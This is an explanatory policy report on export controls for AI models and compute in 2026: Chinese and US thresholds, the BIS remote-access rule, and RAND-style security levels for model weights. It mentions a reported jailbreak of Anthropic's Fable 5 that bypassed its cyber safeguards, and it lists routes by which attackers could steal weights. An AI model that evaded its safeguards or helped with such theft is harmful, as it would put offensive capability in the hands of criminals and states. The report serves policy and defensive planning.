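China's Ministry of Commerce published Announcement 48 on 16 October 2026. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) describes it as a proposal to add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 14 as outright bans and 26 as exports that need a licence. A large model would fall into the licensed group if it met any one of three tests:

- Training used at least 10^26 operations.
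- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability is at a "global leading level", which means a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

The draft would require a licence for the finished weights, important checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code, architecture design, and techniques for improving training or speeding up inference, whereas the American entry mainly covered the weights. A Chinese seller that sends engineers abroad to adapt a model might therefore need permission for what they explain as well as for the file they install.

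The computing test would currently catch nothing. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The size test already catches four models: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

These two tests give such different results because of a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. By the usual naming convention, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token. Training on an assumed 30 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. The model would need around 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Chinese developers are short of chips and favour this design, so counting parameters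 identifies their leading models better than counting operations. But developers also choose how many parameters a model has, and ChinaTalk notes that they could build one with just under 2 trillion.

The ranking test closes that gap but makes it less certain which models qualify. It can draw on evaluations of overall performance, specialised abilities, volume of use, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't name a ranking body. Rankings often disagree. A cheap, fairly weak model could qualify because customers use it heavily. A model could also enter the top ten after the seller signs a contract but before it delivers the file, and the seller would need to know which date counts.

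The registration requirement took effect immediately. A Chinese company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology abroad, or lets a foreign party become its owner or actual controller, and the ministry can add other triggers. The requirement also covers exports that have begun but are not complete. ChinaTalk connects the change-of-control trigger to Meta's agreement in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. The Chinese government used its powers over investment to have that deal reversed. Under the proposed catalogue, it could require an export licence for a similar sale, even if the company had moved its headquarters.

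The ministry's comment period closed on 15 November. Ding and Anderson still called the measure a draft in a Bloomberg report that month. Until the ministry issues a final catalogue, exporters should assume that they must register now and will probably need a licence later.

### How Chinese developers responded

Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A separate part of the announcement would ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Removing a model's offensive abilities could keep it outside the ban, but a model with 2 trillion parameters would still need a licence.

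The timing suggests that the proposal influenced these decisions, though the developers had other reasons for caution. Z.AI carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the announcement. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would soon be able to do real harm in cyberattacks and biology. Alibaba may also have had a commercial reason to keep its best weights private, since it can charge for access to a model that nobody can download.

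However, ChinaTalk also expected the rule to put pressure on developers to publish sooner. The ministry has said that the restriction won't cover technology that is already public, so a developer with a large model nearly ready has a reason to publish it before the rule becomes final.

### Hard cases for the thresholds

The table shows how five invented models would be treated under the American entry before its removal and under the Chinese draft. Each model would be subject to the law in its column.

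| Model | Classification 4E091 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Closed; 2 × 10^25 operations; 1 trillion parameters; in a global top ten | Not controlled | Licence, because of its ranking |
| Closed; 3 × 10^26 operations; the buyer has fine-tuned it | Controlled, unless open models have caught up | Licence |
| Open; 9.5 × 10^25 operations; a company privately adds 8 × 10^24 | Excluded, because the addition is below 10^25 | Public version exempt; private version uncertain |
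| Closed; 9.2 × 10^25 operations, then 1.5 × 10^25 of later training | Controlled, unless open models have caught up | Licence if the ministry counts later training |
| Closed; 2 × 10^25 operations; 2.4 trillion parameters | Not controlled | Licence, because of its size |

Efficient models are the main weakness of a limit based on computing. If the computing needed to reach a given standard kept halving every eight months, as it did on average between 2012 and 2023, a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 could be matched two years later with about 1.25 × 10^25, far below the threshold. That rate may not have lasted, but any steady improvement has the same effect. The 4E091 threshold could rise to exempt models that open ones had overtaken, but the entry had no provision to cover a highly capable model trained with little computing.

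The exclusion for less powerful models would also have been difficult to apply. Officials would have had to estimate how many operations it would take to match the best open model, and the estimate depends on whose training methods they assume. If an efficient Chinese developer had needed only 2 × 10^25 operations, an estimate based on its methods would be below the basic threshold and the exclusion would exempt no models. An estimate based on a less efficient developer's methods might be several times higher. A closed model could even remain controlled after a better open one had appeared, simply because its developer had used more operations to train it.

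Fine-tuned copies are easier to classify, because a copy keeps the training history of the original. A ministry that fine-tunes a controlled model on its own records still has a controlled model, even if it compresses the file. Storing each parameter in 4 bits rather than 8 halves the file size but doesn't change the number of parameters or the total training operations. Distillation is harder to classify, because the small model has its own parameters and its own training run. The operations the large model used to write training examples for it might count as preparing data, which 4E091 left out of the total.

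Whether a model near the threshold needs a licence can depend on when it is exported. In the table's fourth case, the seller could have exported the file without a licence before the later training but would have needed one afterwards. If the buyer had done that training abroad on American chips, the file would have become controlled without crossing a border, and the buyer would have needed an American licence to send the model to a sister company. A seller in that position would need a contract requiring the buyer to record its training and report when the total approached the threshold.

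### European, British and Wassenaar lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, and the EU and British lists draw heavily on those common lists. It is unclear whether the current lists cover the weights of a general-purpose model. An official would first have to decide whether weights are software or technology, which the lists treat under separate notes. The United States classed weights as technology.

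An older edition of the EU list, available from the legal database Lexploria, exempted software "in the public domain". If a similar exemption applies to weights, a European company could transfer a published model without a licence. For closed weights, it is safer to ask the national authority for a ruling before signing a contract. Catch-all controls may apply in any case.

### Publication and free speech

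Publishing the weights would have taken a model out of 4E091. The rule's security guidelines also stated that they did not prevent intentional publication. Oddly, a developer would have needed a licence to send its best model to one Kenyan ministry, and would probably have been refused, but could have published the same weights worldwide without one. China may be stricter. Its registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release, and only technology that is already public is exempt.

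A state can't recover model weights once they are published, whatever the law. A licence attaches conditions to a known recipient, and after publication there may be thousands of recipients whom nobody has identified. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. A seller of hosted access could have closed the hackers' accounts.

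Khawam accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. One plausible chokepoint is the decision to publish, when one company still holds the file. Another is the supply of chips, which limits large-scale use of both published and stolen models. But a small group could probably rent enough chips to load Kimi K3, which at 8 bits per parameter would take 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

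Restricting the publication of model weights raises a constitutional question in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. One can argue that they are, because developers publish them to share knowledge and researchers study them. But weights are numbers that nobody reads as an argument or a story, and most people download them to make a computer perform tasks.

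Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights without waiting for an answer. When American courts have allowed officials to require permission before publication, they have generally expected clear criteria, a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. A test based on operations or parameters would provide clearer criteria than one based on unnamed rankings. A letter imposing a licence requirement on one company, without published criteria, would be harder to defend if the government used it to stop a developer from publishing.

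## Getting a licence to provide remote access

A company that sells hosted access exports no file to classify. As of December 2026, an American company usually needs no export licence to answer a foreign customer's requests from a data centre in the United States. Sanctions law is separate and can forbid services to Iran or to a blacklisted company even if they are not exports.

The US government departed from that position twice in 2026, first with its June order to Anthropic, which lasted 18 days, and then with BIS's November rule on remote access.

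### The older American position

BIS set out its older view in advisory opinions, letters in which it tells exporters how it reads the rules. The rules apply to goods, software and technology that someone ships or transmits. WilmerHale quotes BIS as advising that a company that rents out computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The chips stay where they are and the customer receives only the results.

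According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS first took this view of computing power in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014. BIS similarly considered that no export took place when a foreign customer used software on an American server over a network, provided that the customer could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds an opinion from 2011 and says companies have widely relied on all three.

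This reasoning fits hosted access to an AI model well, but the condition about controlled technology still applies. If a model's answer contained controlled instructions for making a missile part, sending that answer abroad could be an export even if providing access to the model was not.

The reasoning left a gap because a customer can get most of the value of a computer without owning it. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy advanced American chips could rent them in a third country, train a model on them and take the weights home. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of the most advanced chips after BIS tightened its chip controls on China. It attributes much of this to data centres built to serve Chinese customers and says smuggling probably explains some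 of it. Import rankings alone cannot show how much of the computing power Chinese companies used.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown says the letter required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied to every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

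Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards that limited its use for certain cybersecurity tasks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it to fewer customers.

The government feared that people could jailbreak Fable 5, meaning get around its safeguards. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, an American company had told senior officials that researchers knew a way to do it. The method reportedly gave them the model's full ability to find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. If so, anyone with an ordinary account, including a foreign intelligence service, might have obtained abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected users. A letter also takes effect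 at once, while a new regulation can take months.

Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position. It also said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers. Other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

Sorting users would have been hard because a billing address does not reveal nationality, and the account holder is often a company with employees from many countries. Greenberg Traurig points out that customers may also have built the model into internal tools or automated agents that send requests on behalf of people the developer has never dealt with. Anthropic would have needed every such customer to check its own users first.

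Nationality was also a poor guide to who might misuse a jailbreak, since an American criminal could have used the same method. But export law gives the Commerce Department power over what foreign persons receive, not over ordinary sales to Americans, which probably explains the letter's form.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first, but only to this small group.

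On the same day, another American developer announced that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners. The government had requested this without imposing a licence. The developer called the limited launch a short-term step towards wider release.

The Commerce Department withdrew the Anthropic directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The directive had interrupted every customer's service, but it ended before anyone could learn how BIS would handle licence applications for a hosted model.

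### The legal grounds for the letter

The letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. BIS's own regulations also let it tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the items will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia.

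Mayer Brown questions whether either power extends this far. Both require a controlled item and an export of it, and the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as the item. The rule that created classification 4E091 covered model weights. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. A drawing of a valve qualifies because a factory needs it to make the valve. The letter did not name anything that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary for. The government could perhaps have named hacking software, but a model that helps to write such software may not be necessary for writing it.

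Even if the models were controlled items, the letter still depended on treating a customer's use of them over a network as an export. That contradicted the three advisory opinions, which remained on BIS's website. BIS's power over military intelligence is also limited to particular countries, but the letter required a licence whatever the customer's country or occupation. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

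Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the directive and block its enforcement. It argued, among other things, that the directive exceeded the powers Congress had granted. The withdrawal gave Legion most of what it wanted, but also let the government argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

Read broadly, the letter implies that the government could require a licence from any company that offers an AI service to foreigners or employs foreigners to maintain one. But BIS may have been concerned only with models that produce tools for cyberattacks. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could reduce the uncertainty by publishing technical criteria in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list. Developers would then know before launch whether a model was likely to meet the criteria, whereas Anthropic did not know this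 before its launch.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts remote access by regulating the supply of advanced chips, which are themselves controlled items. A supplier needs a licence to send these chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries.

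Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in that group, including Iraq, Lebanon and Cambodia as well as China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany is restricted too, because the rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in a listed country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule on national security grounds, saying that restricted companies could rent computing power to train and run models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. It already required a licence to send advanced chips to these companies, and it describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls".

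Sales of chips and remote access to them still do not get equal treatment. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) began to judge sales of some less powerful chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case if the applicant met certain conditions. Katten says direct sales of more powerful chips still face a presumption of denial. Under the remote-access rule, BIS will judge applications case by case whatever the chip, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of renting a top chip than of buying one.

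### Converting the threshold into chips

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. A data centre therefore passes the threshold of 12,000,000 with its 758th H100.

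National Law Review gives the equivalent for other chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million, or about 1,700 H100s, to each customer every year without a licence.

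The limit restricts training more than it restricts the use of a finished model. If each H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 757 of them would need a little over two years to perform 2 × 10^25 operations, about the size of the largest Chinese training runs. But 757 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold 21 copies of Kimi K3 at 8 bits per parameter. A company could stay under the limit and still fine-tune models or serve many users.

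TPP also measures speed rather than the total amount of computing. A company that rents 800 H100s for a week appears to exceed the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year stays below it despite getting far more computing done.

Law firms differ in how they describe counting computing power across customers. WilmerHale refers to the total access restricted companies receive, while Katten refers to computing power for a single company. Suppose a data centre has two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each. Together they have 12,665,600 TPP, so the operator's supplier needs a licence under WilmerHale's reading but not under Katten's. A cautious operator would add the two together until BIS clarifies the point.

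The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between them. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. They can be far apart, because a digital connection is enough to link them.

The rule does not seem to count together the chips that one customer rents from unconnected providers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three such providers and have 2,100 in total. If it linked the three sites to train one model, the sites might count as linked data centres. But it could run separate copies of a finished model at each site without linking them.

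### Customer checks and changes of use

A supplier cannot protect itself by not asking questions, because knowledge under export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Under the rule, BIS expects suppliers to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. BIS wants the ownership checks so that companies cannot escape the rule through spin-offs and restructuring. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

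Use can also change after delivery. Suppose a Norwegian data centre buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and a year later agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips don't move. The data centre must get a licence before renting out the chips, even if it bought them second-hand and had no part in importing them. Suppliers that ship without a licence have to warn recipients of this requirement, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

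The rule still covers American chips built into a foreign-made server. Export law often exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content, but suppliers cannot rely on that exemption if they know of a prohibited use.

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. They must have the licence by then, so an operator that applies in time could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. Under the rule, those without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which could stop an operator from buying American chips for any of its customers.

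Some operators may already have a problem under an older rule. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS now says this rule always covered data centres where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power. A Chinese customer renting 150 of a small data centre's 200 H100s has only about 2.4 million TPP, but on BIS's reading the supplier still needed a licence. BIS has invited companies that broke the older rule to report themselves.

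Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Wiley also describes the earlier law differently from BIS, saying that export controls did not prevent data centres from offering this kind of remote access. An operator that relied on the advisory opinions would have reason to take legal advice before reporting itself.

### The exception for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use many chips to choose which products or videos to show each user. BIS considers these recommender systems less of a threat and exempts computing power that a restricted company uses only for this purpose. The system may rank, filter or suggest existing content, but it may not generate text, images, software or other new content. The supplier must also report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer's name, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier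 carried out.

The word "exclusively" matters because the same chips can usually train a language model at night. A supplier that relies on the exception therefore needs some assurance about how the chips are used outside busy hours. Many retailers also have chatbots that write answers to shoppers, and they would have to run these separately from the exempt system.

Katten has found a conflict between the regulation and the preamble that BIS published to explain it. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but a passage in the preamble suggests that operators serving them may continue for only 90 days without a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

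### Compute rental and hosted models

The regulation clearly covers compute rental, since it counts the processing performance a restricted company can access. It does not require a licence for hosted access to a model in itself. A licence can be needed only because of the chips the model runs on, and only if they are in a data centre abroad that serves restricted companies on a large scale.

The preamble also covers data centres whose other customers train models for a restricted company or, in words Holland & Knight quotes, are "providing SI models to a D:5 company". Giving the company the weights of a model trained on the rented chips seems to qualify. BIS may also have meant to include letting the company use the model over a network, but the passage does not distinguish between the two.

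If hosted access does count, operators will have to decide how much computing power to attribute to each customer. They could count only the share used to answer a restricted company's requests, or all the chips that run the model. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per active parameter to produce each token, so a model with 95 billion active parameters needs 190 billion. If an H100 sustains 40 trillion operations a second while answering requests, 758 of them can produce about 14 billion tokens a day. Hardly any bank or ministry would need that much, but all the Chinese customers of a popular service together might.

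The table applies the rule to a data centre that is about to buy new H100s. Customers not described as Chinese have no parent company in a restricted country.

| Planned use | Does the supplier need a licence under the November rule? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese developer rents 1,000 chips in Norway | Yes |
| The same developer rents 1,000 chips in Virginia | No, because the chips have not left the United States |
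| A French developer rents 1,000 chips in Norway to train a model for a Chinese company | Yes, according to the preamble |
| A French developer runs a model on 1,000 chips in Norway, and Chinese companies send it requests | Uncertain |
| A Chinese retailer rents 1,000 chips in Norway only to recommend products | No, if the supplier reports the arrangement |
| A Kenyan ministry uses a hosted model in Norway | No |

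The exemption in the second row is surprising for a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese developers. National Law Review explains that the regulation covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and sending chips to Virginia is none of these. American companies' data centres abroad have no similar exemption. Under this rule, an American cloud company could therefore need authorisation to rent a Chinese customer chips in Norway, but not to rent the same customer chips in Virginia.

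A model developer that rents computing capacity may never have to apply for one of these licences, because the applicant must be the chip supplier or whoever controls the chips when their use changes. The developer will still have to tell its data centre who its customers are. Katten advises data centres to ban restricted use and resale in their contracts and to reserve the right to audit customers and suspend service.

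According to a second National Law Review (2026) article, the November rule provides for is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk that chips or related items will be put to the restricted data centre use. Another order like the one to Anthropic, aimed at a hosted model and at all foreign persons, would probably have to rely on the powers the Commerce Department claimed in June.

### The dispute over legal authority

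The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers. According to WilmerHale, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) appears to be claiming a wider power, because the rule also regulates a service that foreign companies provide with chips they already own. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have amended the 2018 law to give BIS authority over remote access. Critics can reasonably ask why BIS needed the bill if it already had that authority.

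WilmerHale reported in November that the bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. The same difficulty arose with the June letter to Anthropic, when Mayer Brown argued that the bill's existence suggested Congress thought BIS needed new authority to control remote access.

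BIS has a strong legal case for applying the rule to new shipments, since export controls have long depended on what a buyer will do with the goods. Its case is weaker for chips already installed abroad, because it has to call a new rental contract a transfer even though the chips have not moved or changed hands. The 90-day requirement seems to have the weakest legal basis, because it applies to data centres whose chips and customers may both have stayed the same. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition those data centres would be breaking.

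The rule was also unusual because the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an important step towards closing gaps that China had exploited for years.

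The rule is binding, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites to be among the main issues for industry. Wiley considers that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on remote access but does not overturn it, so an exporter can still cite the advisory opinions for ordinary hosted software.

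## Protecting weights from theft at a site abroad

A seller that may lawfully send model weights abroad still has to decide whether the site is secure enough to hold them. A criminal group, an employee, the host state or a third state could try to steal them. The buyer might also copy them, but it already has lawful access to the system, so preventing this takes different safeguards.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report grades the possible attackers, lists the ways they could reach the weights, and sorts the defences into five levels. Several later projects build on this method.

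### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades an attack by the resources behind it:

1. Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack targets at random
2. Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort
3. Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups and disgruntled employees
4. Intelligence agencies and leading state-backed groups on routine operations
5. The most capable states on the few operations they treat as top priorities

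The security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these grades. A site at SL3, for example, should stop most attacks of the first three grades.

The same state can mount attacks of both the fourth grade (routine operations) and the fifth (top-priority operations). RAND estimates that the most capable states can carry out more than 100 routine operations a year but give only a handful top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to the work of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

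The seller has to judge how badly a state would want to steal the model. In April testimony, Lohn (2026) argued that stealing American AI technology could help China build up its own industry and undermine American markets and influence. A leading general-purpose model would serve both aims, but one that only summarises patient records would do little for either.

### The 38 attack routes

RAND lists 38 routes that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine groups:

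| Group | Routes | What the attacker relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws in software, including some its maker does not know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Stolen or guessed logins, or staff who give them away |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Weaknesses in the system that checks logins and permissions |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings, or another copy with weaker protection |
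| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in AI software, or imitation of the model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that equipment gives off, or ways into isolated networks |
| Physical access | 7 | Entry to the building or its equipment, up to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Outside suppliers of equipment, code or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, or a recruit placed on the staff |

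RAND included an attack route if it found real cases, if most experts who commented thought the route likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. With the experts' help, it then scored each route from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. The score reflects how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection.

These scores help determine the security level at which each defence first appears. If a route scores 1 for the first two grades and 3 for criminal syndicates, the defence against it first appears at SL3. Eight routes scored 1 for the first three grades but higher for states, so a company that worries only about criminals can reasonably omit defences against those eight.

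The scores are rough combinations of expert opinions, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states. Each score covers one operation, so it understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. An attack route that works one time in ten has about a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9^10).

Strong protection against one type of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. RAND gives the example of a breach at the password company LastPass. It began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in software whose maker had released a fix more than two years earlier, so better guards at the data centre would not have helped.

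### What each level adds

SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as using a reputable cloud provider, updating software and requiring a second proof of identity at login. At SL2 the organisation keeps the weights on servers rather than laptops, encrypts them, tracks every copy and has outsiders test its defences. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

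At SL3, the organisation plans for an attacker who may already work for it or know its systems better than the people who built them. Authorised staff use the weights only through a restricted program that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The organisation sweeps its premises for hidden devices and checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. It also needs two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. Some of the experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

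SL4 requires four independent layers of security, and the organisation stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave and protects the monitoring logs, and confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. The organisation bans personal devices near the equipment, occasionally tests employees' integrity and vets its investors. Its security team needs experience of dealing with intelligence agencies and the authority to maintain its position when other departments object.

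The limit on outgoing data works because a model's answers take up far less space than its weights. If each token takes about 4 bytes, a site that sends out 1,000 tokens a second needs 4 kilobytes a second, and a thief using all of that capacity would need almost eight years to remove a 1-terabyte model. With a limit high enough for a busy service that sends out 50,000 tokens a second, the theft would take about two months. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, and others thought them ineffective and damaging to legitimate work. Both could be right, since a limit that suits one ministry's installation may be nearly useless for a public service.

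At SL5 the organisation stores the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies it needs to serve users. Everyone who enters the site has an escort, and hardware and software come from the organisation itself or from exceptionally reliable suppliers. SL5 requires eight independent layers of security. Security takes priority over keeping the service running, so staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. A buyer would have to accept some longer outages. In 2024 RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that it would probably require help from national security agencies.

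### What has changed since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies, has since begun turning the top level into a detailed standard. Its first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, where only tested and signed code can run. Two authorised people must always be present, and the rooms have no windows and are shielded against stray radio signals. Large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted drives.

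The task force wants AI companies to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It wrote the draft for a developer that has AI do much of its research on a network with no outside connection, so the draft is of limited use to a seller that needs to serve customers from a foreign site.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is closer to what a seller needs. It concluded in August that builders could now use proven technology to construct SL5 sites for running finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses one-way data links, and relies on mathematical proofs that key components work as intended. Users must accept limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

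That differs markedly from RAND's 2024 conclusion, but in the new report RAND only presents a design and urges others to start on detailed plans and prototypes. Thiergart and colleagues also found that current AI chips fall short of SL5, partly because their makers don't design them to resist physical attack. Someone will have to build a working site and seriously try to break into it to find out whether RAND's design overcomes such weaknesses.

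Work on the lower levels and on general standards is also at an early stage. For a July workshop, NIST (2026), the American standards agency, scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a government framework for AI data centres. In the same month it published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations.

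Existing data centre standards have some large gaps. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, by the American think tank FAI, warns that monitoring methods from ordinary business computing may not cope with the volume of data at an AI site. It also found that, outside classified facilities, the standards rarely require enough protection against stray signals. A RAND report discusses who might enforce a better standard, including a government regulator or an industry body that certifies companies. Until somebody enforces one, a licensing official who wants SL3 at a foreign site will have to check each security measure there individually.

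### How a foreign location changes the risk

RAND's security levels mostly assume that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND warns that the levels understate how hard it is to protect weights in a country whose intelligence services have a record of using state power for domestic cyber or physical operations. A site abroad can meet every SL4 requirement and still be vulnerable to the host government.

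*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, argues that the useful question is which assets and tasks can go to which countries, and on what conditions. It says the severity of the risks depends on who operates the site, what work is done there and how closely the host state's aims match those of the United States. The paper sets out a research project that Google's charitable arm helps to fund, and leaves estimates of how likely each threat is to later papers.

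**The host state's powers.** A host government may have legal authority to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Brookings points out that this applies even to close allies, whose laws and intelligence services do not always serve American interests. An order to local employees achieves less if they cannot decrypt the weights alone, so a seller has good reason to make decryption also require approval from someone in another country. The host state could still seize machines that are already running the model, or punish local staff when the head office refuses to cooperate.

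Physical security also depends on the host state. The SL5 draft follows American rules for secret facilities, which require guards to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its material. At a foreign site, the responders will often be local guards or police, who are useful against burglars but may not try to stop their own government.

**Locally hired staff.** An employer abroad may be unable to check an applicant's past as thoroughly as it could at home. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough for SL5 even with American staff, and ask whether the government would have to help. Abroad, the host government is probably best placed to help, but it could use the process to place its own recruit. Local employees may also have families whom the host state, or a criminal group, can threaten. Requiring a second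 approval from someone outside the country reduces the damage that one local employee can do.

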